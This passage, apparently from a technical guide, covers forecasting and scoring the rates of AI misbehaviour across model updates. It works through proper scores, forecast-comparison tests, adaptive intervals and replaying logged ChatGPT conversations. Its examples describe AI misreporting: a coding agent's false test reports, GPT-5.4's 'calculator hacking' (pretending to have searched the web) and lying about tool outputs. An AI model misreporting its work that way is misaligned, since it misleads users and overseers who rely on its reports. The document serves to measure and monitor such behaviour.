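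If the team publishes only an interval, it can use the interval score that Gneiting and Raftery propose. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval of 18 to 58 scores 40 when the count is 36 and 120 when it is 60. The narrower interval of 25 to 48 scores 23 and 503 for the same counts.

Past scores can also show how to improve the forecasts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, splits the Brier score by comparing the issued forecasts with recalibrated ones and with the long-run average. Suppose the team forecast 2% in half of its weeks, when the actual rate averaged 3%, and 6% in the other half, when it averaged 5%. Its Brier score is the same as if it had forecast 4% every week. The forecasts distinguished bad weeks from good ones, but exaggerated the difference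 enough to cancel the benefit. Replacing 2% with 3% and 6% with 5% would improve the score if the pattern continues.

### Fixing the test in advance

A team that chooses how to score its forecasts after seeing the outcomes can often choose which forecast wins. In the two-week example, scoring only the first week favours persistence, and scoring only the second favours the base rate. The choice between log loss and the Brier score determines which of the two comes second overall. The team should therefore fix these things before anyone sees the outcomes: the definition, the grader, the time window, the forecasts, the references, the score, the treatment of zero counts and dropped tasks, and any statistical test.

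Williams and colleagues revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after release but left the categories, window, scoring rule and tests unchanged. They had filed all of these with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The reference forecasts need the same protection. Correcting the mistyped previous rate for fabricated facts, just one of 20 categories, changed which method had the lower average loss.

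If a supplier retires the grading model halfway through the window, the team will have to regrade the logs and recompute its forecasts. It should publish this as a changed test, because the recomputed forecasts are not the ones it registered.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

In 2024 Chan proposed using forecasts of this kind to judge how well developers understand their AI systems. In his "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of some tests of a model and predicts the results of different ones without running them. Someone else then compares the predictions with what the model does. In his main example, a regulator writes the new tests and supervises the developer while it predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator demands more caution if the accuracy of the developer's predictions is close to 50%.

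Chan credits an earlier post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, with suggesting that understanding be judged by how well people predict a model's behaviour in new situations. The post expressed doubt that success at predicting ordinary behaviour would carry over to the dangerous behaviour that matters most. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had also proposed a research programme on predictability. Chan added a concrete procedure for testing predictability.

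Yes-or-no accuracy would not work for the coding agent, because someone who understood nothing about it could have been right 98% of the time under the earlier versions by always answering that a task would contain no false report. Chan's other suggested standard suits rare behaviours better. It compares the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. The control group plays the same role as a reference forecast.

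Chan also suggested that a regulator could discourage developers from exaggerating risks by grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or by penalising developers who consistently overestimate. A calibration record would show consistent overestimation, and a proper score would remove the incentive for it.

Chan was unsure whether the exercise would be worthwhile, because a developer that doubts its tests represent real use could run more of them. Prediction accuracy might also vary too little between developers to be informative. These objections are weaker when the forecast is about future deployment, since nobody can run next week's traffic in advance. But Chan also warned that a developer might adjust its test results to match its predictions. That risk remains when one company makes the forecast, owns the logs and runs the grader.

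Later work has addressed parts of Chan's proposal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that observations of a competent agent allow only partial predictions of its behaviour in new conditions, and derives tight bounds on those predictions. Williams and colleagues cite the proposal as a natural benchmark for understanding AI systems and apply a version of it to ChatGPT. Their version is closer to the coding agent's problem than Chan's because the forecasts concern behaviour rates in actual use instead of success on a second set of tests.

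## Comparing forecasters when behaviour shifts

Even a proper score can rank the wrong forecaster first if behaviour rarely changes during the record. Suppose the team grades 100 of the coding agent's tasks each week. The true rate is 2% for the first 20 weeks, then an update raises it to 6% for the last four. One forecaster always gives the base rate of 2%. The other uses persistence, repeating last week's measured rate with the Jeffreys correction. The table shows how far each forecaster's expected log loss exceeds that of someone who knew the true rate every week.

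| Period | Base rate | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 quiet weeks | 0 | 9.0 |
| First week after the break | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Next three weeks | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| All 24 weeks | 10.7 | 13.5 |

The base rate scores better overall, although its extra loss after the break is more than twice that of persistence. Persistence loses about 0.45 a week by copying the noise in last week's sample, or about 9 in total over the 20 quiet weeks. With only 13 quiet weeks, persistence would have scored better, even though neither forecaster had changed. The average score over a year therefore depends heavily on how many quiet weeks it contains.

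Economists have the same difficulty when they choose between models. Giacomini and Rossi (2007) warn in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* that a policymaker may pick the model with the best average record even though its rival has forecast better recently.

### Breaking down the scores

The team can avoid this by reporting scores separately for each regime (a period in which the rate is roughly constant). It should also split them by time since the last change. In the first week after the break, both forecasters do about equally badly because neither has any data from the new regime. From the second week, the base rate's extra loss is about five times that of persistence.

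After a break, persistence has no advantage until the break is older than the forecast horizon. If the team forecasts four weeks ahead, the persistence forecasts for all four weeks after the break are based on quiet weeks, and their extra loss is about 12, compared with 10.7 for the base rate.

The team has to choose the regimes without using the outcomes. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) shows that its method for comparing forecasters also works on a subset of periods, provided the rule for including a period uses only information available before its outcome. The team could therefore use "the four weeks after any update" but not "the weeks in which the rate jumped", which depends on the outcomes and rewards people who always predict trouble. Someone who forecast 6% every week would have no extra loss in the four weeks after the break, but an extra loss of about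 38 in the 20 quiet weeks.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

To compare methods fairly, the team can have each one forecast from successive dates, called origins, using only what was known on each date.

1. On Monday, save a copy of all the graded logs and the record of changes to the agent.
2. Have each method make its forecasts from that copy. Any quantity that a method estimates, such as the prior strength or the discount factor, has to come from the same data.
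3. Wait until the forecast period ends.
4. Grade a sample of the period's tasks under the rules fixed in advance.
5. Score the forecasts and store the scores with the horizon, the agent's version and the time since the last change.
6. Move the origin forward a week and repeat.

The team can also run this procedure on last year's logs, which is much quicker. But it then has to reconstruct what it would have known each Monday.

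Giacomini and White argue in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003) that comparisons of forecasters should evaluate the whole forecasting method, including the estimation procedure and the choice of data window. A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are poorly estimated or change over time. They compared three ways of forecasting eight American economic series from a data set of 146. For the four price indexes, none did noticeably better than a simple autoregression. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage appeared best, while a procedure that searched for the best set of predictors often did worse than naive forecasts.

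Late labels are probably the most common way for information from the future to get into a replay. If grading takes more than a week, Monday's persistence forecast has to use a count from two weeks earlier. In the example, this would raise its total extra loss from 13.5 to 16.0. A replay that ignored the delay would make persistence look better than it could have been in practice. Each label therefore needs two dates, one for the task and one for when the grade became available. If the team later corrects a label, it should also keep the original.

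Tuning can also leak later outcomes into earlier forecasts. If the team tries ten discount factors on a year of logs and reports the best score, even its January forecasts depend on data from the whole year. The team can avoid this by choosing the discount factor at each forecast origin using only earlier scores, or by tuning on the first half of the year and testing on the second. Williams and colleagues reduced this risk by filing their revised forecasts before they saw the outcomes.

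The third leak comes from drawing the regime boundaries after looking at the scores. Moving the start of "the unstable period" a week earlier or later can often change which method scores best in that period. Dates from the deployment record are safer. If a break has no known cause, the team can use the date its detector raised an alarm, since a forecaster would have known that date at the time.

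### Testing the average difference

The standard test for whether one forecaster is really better comes from a 1995 paper by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two forecasters' losses in week $t$, and $\bar d$ its average over $n$ weeks. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}},$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is an estimate of the variance of $d_t$ that allows for correlation between nearby weeks. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the statistic should lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of long records. In the 24-week example, the base rate's expected lead is less than half a standard error, so the test would usually find no significant difference.

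The test assumes that the expected difference is the same throughout the record, but in the example it changes sign after the break. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the expected difference varies over time, the test's false-positive rate falls to zero in long records, which means the test requires more evidence than it should. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli add that tests of the average have little power to detect a forecaster who does better in only part of the record.

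The variance is harder to estimate at longer horizons. Four-week-ahead forecasts made on successive Mondays, for example, cover overlapping periods, so their errors are correlated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the estimate can often be negative in small samples. When it is, the team can't calculate the statistic without changing how it estimates the variance.

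### Which forecaster to use next

A team usually wants to know which forecaster to trust next week. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) presents a test of whether information available today predicts which one will be more accurate. The team can run such a test by regressing each week's difference between the two forecasters' losses on facts known beforehand, such as the previous difference and whether there was a recent update. If these facts predict the difference, the team can use the regression to choose next week's forecaster, as in the two-step rule the paper proposes.

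In the example, this approach might suggest using the base rate in quiet periods and switching to persistence for three weeks, starting one week after an update. That would reduce the total extra loss from 10.7 to 4.2. But the rule is based on a single break, and it does worse on the agent's 12 earlier updates. Compared with always using the base rate, it would reduce the loss by about 6.5 after the update that tripled the rate, and by about 0.9 after each of the two moderate changes, if those were doublings. It would increase the loss by up to 1.3 after each of the other nine. Over all 12 updates, the reductions would total about 8 and the increases up to 12. Credibility weighting is probably a better response to an update because it lets the recent counts move the forecast gradually.

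The Giacomini–White test allows the distribution of outcomes to change, which makes it more realistic than the Diebold–Mariano test. Giacomini and White note that official economic series can change because agencies revise definitions or lose staff. An agent's measured rate can similarly change when the grader changes. However, the test assumes short memory, meaning that the effects of past events fade reasonably quickly. This rules out a rate that follows a random walk.

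*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that the null hypothesis can't be true when a method re-estimates its parameters from a rolling window. For example, if an unlucky sample has just pushed the persistence forecast to 5% while the true rate is 2%, the base rate can be expected to do better next week. After a more typical sample, the two will be about equally accurate. They therefore can't have equal expected accuracy every week, given what is known at the time. A rejection may show only that one method's estimates are noisy. It seems safer to use the regression to look for useful patterns and then check them on later weeks.

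### Tracking relative performance

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test checks for changes in which forecaster is more accurate. It averages the loss difference over a moving window, divides it by its standard error, and plots the result against two boundary lines. If the curve crosses either line, the test rejects the hypothesis that the forecasters were equally accurate throughout. In the example, with a 12-week window, the base rate would lead by an expected 0.45 a week at the start, and persistence by about 0.2 a week at the end.

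Krueger's software for the test accepts windows from 10% to 90% of the record. In a 24-week record, a 10% window would contain only two or three weeks, too few for a reliable average. A long window gives a steadier average but mixes the weeks after a break with the quiet weeks before it. The boundary lines also rely on large-sample theory, so they are at best a rough guide for a record this short.

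If the team expects a single lasting change in which forecaster is better, a more specialised test has more power. *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) provides one, the One-Time Reversal test. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests applying standard tests for structural change to the average loss difference instead.

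Testing whether the behaviour rate has changed is not enough to tell whether the forecasters' relative accuracy has changed. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, persistence would become more accurate relative to the base rate if the team graded more tasks each week, even if the behaviour rate stayed the same. A break may also affect two similar methods about equally and leave the difference in their accuracy unchanged.

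### Checking the results every week

A team that checks the scores every week will be tempted to stop the comparison as soon as one method appears to be winning. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this kind of early stopping. Choe and Ramdas simulated two equally accurate forecasters and checked the results continuously. The chance of having falsely declared a winner passed the intended 5% after roughly 100 rounds with the Diebold–Mariano test, and after roughly 1,000 with Giacomini and White's.

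One method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for the average score difference so far. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value for its date, so the team can check as often as it likes and stop at any time. In an equivalent version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the first forecaster is no better than the second on average. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the gambler has 20 units.

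The method makes almost no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, and it allows the score difference to change over time. Its main version requires the differences to be bounded. They are bounded under the Brier score, but under log loss only if the team keeps all forecasts within fixed limits. The team should also treat each week as one round and use the week's average score, so that bunched failures don't count as separate evidence.

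Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Betting odds predicted the winners better than the website FiveThirtyEight did, but this took about 10,000 games to become clear, mainly because small differences in skill take a lot of data to confirm. Continuous checking contributed less to the delay. In a simulation where one forecaster suddenly pulled ahead, the method detected the difference nearly as quickly as the ordinary tests.

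Longer-range forecasts are harder to compare this way. For forecasts made four weeks ahead, the method splits the record into four interleaved series (the first is weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on), then combines the evidence from all four. Each series would contain only 13 weeks a year.

### The shortage of breaks

None of these tests can make up for a lack of breaks. The agent has 10,000 archived tasks, but only three of its 12 updates changed the rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. The sample size for comparing two methods after a break is therefore three. If the methods are equally good, there is a one in four chance that the same one will do better after all three breaks.

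A sign test, which counts how often each method does better, needs at least six breaks to reach the usual 5% significance level, even if one method does better every time. If one method truly does better after 80% of breaks, the team needs about 20 breaks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a break occurs once every four updates, that takes 80 updates, or nearly seven years at one update a month.

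Tracking 20 behaviours provides fewer than 20 independent comparisons between forecasters, because one faulty update can change many behaviours at once. If the winning method on one behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 with the winning method on another, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 20 comparisons from one update provide about as much information as two independent ones. Results from other products would add more information, provided that those products are updated separately and break in similar ways.

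The team can supplement its record with simulated breaks by adding false reports to a quiet stretch of logs, raising the rate to 4% or 6%, and measuring how quickly each method responds. This shows reliably how the methods handle the breaks that someone thought to simulate, but not how often such breaks happen in practice. For a team with three real breaks, it seems reasonable to use simulation to rule out clearly bad methods, then average the forecasts of the rest instead of choosing one.

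### Intervals that respond to misses

The team could keep one forecaster and adjust its intervals when outcomes start to fall outside them, instead of choosing among forecasters. Conformal inference builds an interval from the sizes of a method's past errors. For a 90% interval, it finds a distance at least as large as about 90% of those errors and extends the forecast by that distance on each side. The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, and a break in behaviour violates this condition.

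Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the nominal miss rate after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to build the current interval. The error term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it slightly. A larger step size γ makes these adjustments larger.

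Suppose the agent's intervals have a 10% target and miss three weeks in a row after a break.

| Point in the run | $\alpha_t$ with γ = 0.05 | $\alpha_t$ with γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.100 | 0.1000 |
| After one miss | 0.055 | 0.0955 |
| After two misses | 0.010 | 0.0910 |
| After three misses | −0.035 | 0.0865 |

With the larger step, the first two misses raise the intervals' nominal coverage from 90% to 94.5% and then 99%. After the third miss, $\alpha_t$ is negative, so the interval covers every possible rate from 0 to 100%. Each success then adds only 0.005 to $\alpha_t$, so the team gets seven weeks of useless intervals before $\alpha_t$ returns to zero. With the smaller step, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, three misses raise nominal coverage from 90% to only about 91.4%, and $\alpha_t$ would fall below zero after 23 consecutive misses.

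A short history makes the problem worse. If the team has 20 past errors, all from quiet weeks, a 99% interval extends only as far as the largest of them. If the break causes larger errors, the interval will keep missing until $\alpha_t$ turns negative or enough new errors enter the history.

Gibbs and Candès prove that over $T$ periods, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

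This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it concerns the long-run miss rate. With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, the bound is 181/T. To guarantee a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target, the team would need about 3,600 weekly forecasts, or 70 years. A step of 0.05 reduces that to 380 weeks. Actual performance is usually much better than the bound, but Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the worst case after a bad start.

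Coverage can also look good on average but be poor after a break. Intervals that contained the true value in all 20 quiet weeks but missed it in two of the four weeks after the break would have 92% coverage overall, but only 50% after the break. The team should report coverage and width by time since the last change, as it does with scores.

Published tests mostly measure long-run performance. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and found that the adaptive intervals performed well for all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For four stocks chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, they plotted coverage averaged over 500 trading days, about two years. That average shows that the adaptive method recovered, but a run of misses in the first few days of a crisis may not show up in it.

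A larger step is better when the distribution changes more, but a team can't know in advance how large the next change will be. It could run several step sizes in parallel and give more weight to those that have performed well recently, much as fixed share does with forecasters. It could also widen the intervals temporarily after every update. The second approach seems more useful for a team that forecasts weekly, because it uses the deployment record and doesn't have to wait for the first miss.

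### Forecasts that lead to a fix

A useful forecast may change the outcome. Suppose the team forecasts a rate of 6% for next week, so engineers roll back the update after two days and the rate falls from 6% to 2%. The week's rate then averages about 3.1%. Under log loss, a 2% forecast beats a 6% forecast whenever the observed rate is below about 3.7%, so a forecaster who saw no problem gets the better score. If this happens often, the team may conclude that its warnings are false alarms and stop acting on them.

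Choe and Ramdas's method remains statistically valid here because it allows outcomes to depend on the forecasts. However, it compares forecasts with what happened, not with what would have happened without the warning. It would correctly find that the 2% forecast was closer to the week's rate, but that is not a fair test of the warning. The team can deal with this in three ways.

The most direct way to estimate the rate of false reports without the fix is to keep some traffic on the unfixed version. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a week and the team leaves a random 10% on the unfixed version, the estimate comes from those 100 tasks. At a true rate of 6%, its standard error is 2.4 percentage points. Leaving them unfixed results in about four additional false reports a week. Randomly assigning whole projects to each version avoids mixing the two within a project, where a false note written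 by the unfixed version could mislead the fixed one.

An approach that takes less work is to make the forecast conditional, for instance "6% if this version stays in service all week, and 2% if we roll it back on Monday". The team then scores only the forecast whose condition was met. This is fair if the team decides on Monday, before the week's outcomes are known. If it decides on Thursday after reading the logs, the weeks without a rollback will tend to be the ones that went well.

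Conditional forecasts also leave gaps in the record. If the team rolls back every version with a forecast above 5%, it will never score a no-action forecast above 5%, so it can't learn whether those forecasts were too high. A forecaster who knows this could exaggerate without being caught. The team could fill the gap by occasionally choosing one of these versions at random and leaving it in service, but this has the same drawback as keeping some traffic on the faulty version.

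The third approach is to log every intervention, recording when it happened, what changed, which tasks it affected and whether a forecast prompted it. The team can then score the 6% forecast on the two days before the rollback. That is only about 29 tasks at 100 graded tasks a week, so the evidence is weak, but it comes from the version the forecast was about. The log can't show whether the rate would have stayed at 6% for the rest of the week without the rollback.

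The team should always keep logs, because logging takes little effort and the other two approaches depend on it. Conditional forecasts are worth adding wherever a forecast could lead to a rollback. Whether to keep traffic on a faulty version depends on the harm. Keeping it there may be acceptable if the fault is false test reports and a reviewer checks the code before anyone uses it. If the agent were deleting customers' files, the team should fix every copy at once, even though it would then never know how accurate the warning was.

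## Replaying logged conversations through a new model

The forecasts described so far estimate a new version's rate from earlier versions or from its own first logs. A team can get evidence before those logs exist by having the new version respond to recent conversations users had with the old one, then counting how often its answers show the behaviour. This is called deployment simulation. The evidence is more direct than an old behaviour rate because the answers come from the new version, but a replay can differ from real use in ways that are hard to notice beforehand.

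### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a user's message. The part that remains is the prefix, and it includes the old model's earlier answers.
2. Have the candidate (the model awaiting release) write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Audit the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
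4. Freeze the grader's instructions and grade every answer. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, grade a sample of real answers in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose the coding agent's team replays 1,000 recent tasks through the agent's next version and finds 30 false reports. The team forecasts a false-report rate of 3%, with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. It doesn't need to adjust for a recent shift towards long tasks, because the replayed tasks already reflect that shift.

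The new model writes only one answer per prefix, and the earlier turns still come from the old model. If the old agent wrote in a project's notes that all tests pass, the new agent starts with that note, even if it would never have written it. Replaying several turns might reduce this problem, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

### Tests on four ChatGPT models

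The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For each of the last three models, the researchers replayed its predecessor's conversations through it to forecast its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, unlike those for GPT-5.4. The data excluded business customers, the API, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attachments, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat.

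Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across the 60 pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast that nothing would change.

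Predicting which rates will rise and which will fall is a harder test for the simulation. OpenAI's usual evaluation, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three launches. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

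Three of the six failures for Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where the models produced no unsafe answers to the test prompts, so the evaluation couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. In the 14 cases where rates moved less, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. The simulation therefore seems better at spotting large changes, though some of its lead comes from a category that Challenging Prompts can't measure.

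The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

The study also tested the audit in step 3 on calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. Calculator hacking is the only new misalignment the researchers know of in this ChatGPT traffic, and it was fairly common, so the test is weak evidence of how well the audit finds rarer types. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new type would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns, and the audit of real conversations found none. That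 conclusion depends on the audit never missing a type with at least ten cases in the sample.

### The comparison with no change

Correctly predicting the direction of a change doesn't show that the simulation beats a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Williams and colleagues tested the average difference in log loss with a sign-flip test, which recalculates the average for every possible way of reversing the signs of the categories' differences. About 66% of these combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that simulation is better on average.

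Three categories largely determined that average:

| Category | Previous rate | Simulation | Observed | Simulation's extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +100 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97 |
| Other 17 combined | | | | +5 |

The rates are cases per 100,000 turns. The last column is the simulation's log loss minus the no-change forecast's over 100,000 turns, so a negative number means the simulation did better.

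Lying about tools is the closest of the 20 categories to the coding agent's false test reports, since it covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. Its rate more than tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. A forecast of no change would have been far too low. The rate of another similar category, claiming to have finished work that isn't finished, barely changed, and the simulation was off by 9%. Both results are encouraging for the agent's team, although they come from chat rather than long coding tasks.

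The simulation had a smaller error than the forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine whose rates changed less. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a forecast of no change can't do well where a rate changes a lot. A team also can't use the pattern to decide when to trust the simulation, since nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

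The team does know which rates the simulation predicts will change. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the previous real rate by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in four of them and less accurate in the other four. In three of the four where it was less accurate, it forecast a fall and the rate rose. The only increase of this size that it forecast, in lying about tools, did happen. So few cases are only weak evidence, but a forecast that a problem will shrink should probably be trusted less than a forecast that it will grow.

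The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with a forecast of no change, so a reader could easily conclude that the simulation had beaten every alternative.

### Amendments and corrections

The team had replaced its first forecasts in April, before looking at the outcomes. Afterwards it corrected the mistyped previous rate for fabricated facts and a programming error in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The study reports the tests for each stage:

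| Stage | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat the no-change forecast at any stage. The final p-value makes its advantage over Challenging Prompts look more secure than it is. Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Only the forecasts in the first row were filed entirely before release, and they passed neither test.

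Challenging Prompts was also a fairly weak baseline in this test. To turn its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 11.4. This category and two others account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage in log loss.

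The corrections did not alter the April forecasts themselves, so anyone can still compare those with other simple forecasts.

### Averaging the two forecasts

Since the simulation and the no-change forecast fail in different categories, a combination might do better than either. The calculation below is not in the study. It uses the published rates after the fact, so it can suggest a method to test but can't show that the method works.

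Averaging the two forecasts on a log scale gives the square root of their product. For lying about tools, this is √(198.2 × 65.0) ≈ 114 per 100,000 turns. A log-scale average suits these rates because the errors are multiplicative. Its log loss is also never higher than the mean of the two forecasts' log losses.

| Forecast | Extra log loss | Average error factor | Worst error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
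| No change | 171 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Simulation | 235 | 1.75 | 21 |
| Log-scale average | 156 | 1.74 | 8 |

Extra log loss here is the forecast's log loss minus that of a forecaster who knew the observed rates, summed over the 20 categories for 100,000 turns. The average error factor is a geometric mean.

The combination has the lowest loss, about 9% below that of the no-change forecast, and it beats no change in 12 of the 20 categories. But without the category for lying about tools, it would have done worse than no change, and a sign-flip test comparing the two on all the categories gives a p-value of about 0.4. Equal weighting is still a sensible starting point, because the two forecasts had similar error factors and the combination avoids the simulation's most extreme miss. A team should fix the weights before its next release and then test them on that release.

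Replaying more conversations wouldn't remove errors of this kind. Suppose the coding agent's replay gives 3% and is typically off by a factor of 1.75, or about 1.7 percentage points. A random sample of about 100 live tasks would have the same typical error, so even a replay of a million tasks should count as about 100 observations when the team combines it with the base rate. With a base rate of 2% and a prior strength of 300 tasks, the replay gets a weight of 100/(100 + 300) = 0.25, and the forecast is about 2.3%. The 1.75 figure comes from much rarer behaviours in a different product, so the team should replace it with one from its own record as soon as it has one.

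### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because users bring different requests after release, or because the replay environment doesn't behave like the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well as on prefixes from GPT-5.2. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed rate}} = \frac{\text{replay on old prefixes}}{\text{replay on new prefixes}} \times \frac{\text{replay on new prefixes}}{\text{observed rate}}.$$

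The first ratio is the prefix error, because both replays use the same model and environment and differ only in the conversations. The second is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same and the only difference is between replay and real use. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below it, the errors partly cancel, and the forecast makes the method look more accurate than it is.

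For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed that difference.

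If the replay environment changes the old and new models' rates of a behaviour by the same factor, the team can correct for this by replaying both models. Suppose the coding agent's current version makes false reports in 6% of live tasks but 4% of replayed ones, and the new version makes them in 3% of replayed tasks. The new version's rate is a quarter lower in replay, so the adjusted forecast for live tasks is 6% × 3/4 = 4.5%, instead of 3%.

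The study's appendix lists simulated rates for the outgoing and incoming models in the nine disallowed-content categories, so it is possible to try this adjustment on the three launches. The table gives average error factors, again calculated after the fact:

| Launch | No change | Simulation | Previous rate × simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
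| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The adjusted simulation was more accurate than the raw one for two launches and less accurate for the third. The adjustment works only if the distortion is the same for both models. The most accurate method was different for each launch, so a method's success on one launch is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. For GPT-5.2, assuming no change was more accurate than either simulation.

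### Using the most recent conversations

The study's GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026, and the team measured GPT-5.4's rates from March 12 to 26. The newest prefixes were nearly six weeks old when measurement began, and the sample period included the winter holidays. Since rates varied considerably within each deployment, the date of a conversation may matter as much as which model answers it.

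That favours recent prefixes, which are also easy to collect. The coding agent's team could take most of its sample from the last two weeks before release and keep a smaller sample from earlier months to cover unusual tasks. It should weight the two samples by their expected shares of next week's traffic, as in direct standardisation, because pooling them without weights would bring back the earlier months' mix of tasks.

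Once the new version is live, the team can check how much the traffic has changed before there are enough failures to measure the new behaviour rate. The share of long tasks, for example, is visible within days. If it has risen, the team can reweight the graded replays and issue a corrected forecast. Reweighting can't correct for requests that users make only because of something the new version can do.

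### Simulating the tools

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a task, and many of those calls depend on files or services that have since changed. The team can't safely connect the candidate model to live systems, because it might delete real files while the team is testing whether it would.

Williams and colleagues gave the tool calls to a second language model, which generated the response each tool would plausibly have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The tool simulator could run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the original session. It could also read the original session, search a database of past tool calls and responses, and consult network services without changing anything.

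To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, it did so in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's summary describes the simulated rates as "just about" within the error bars.

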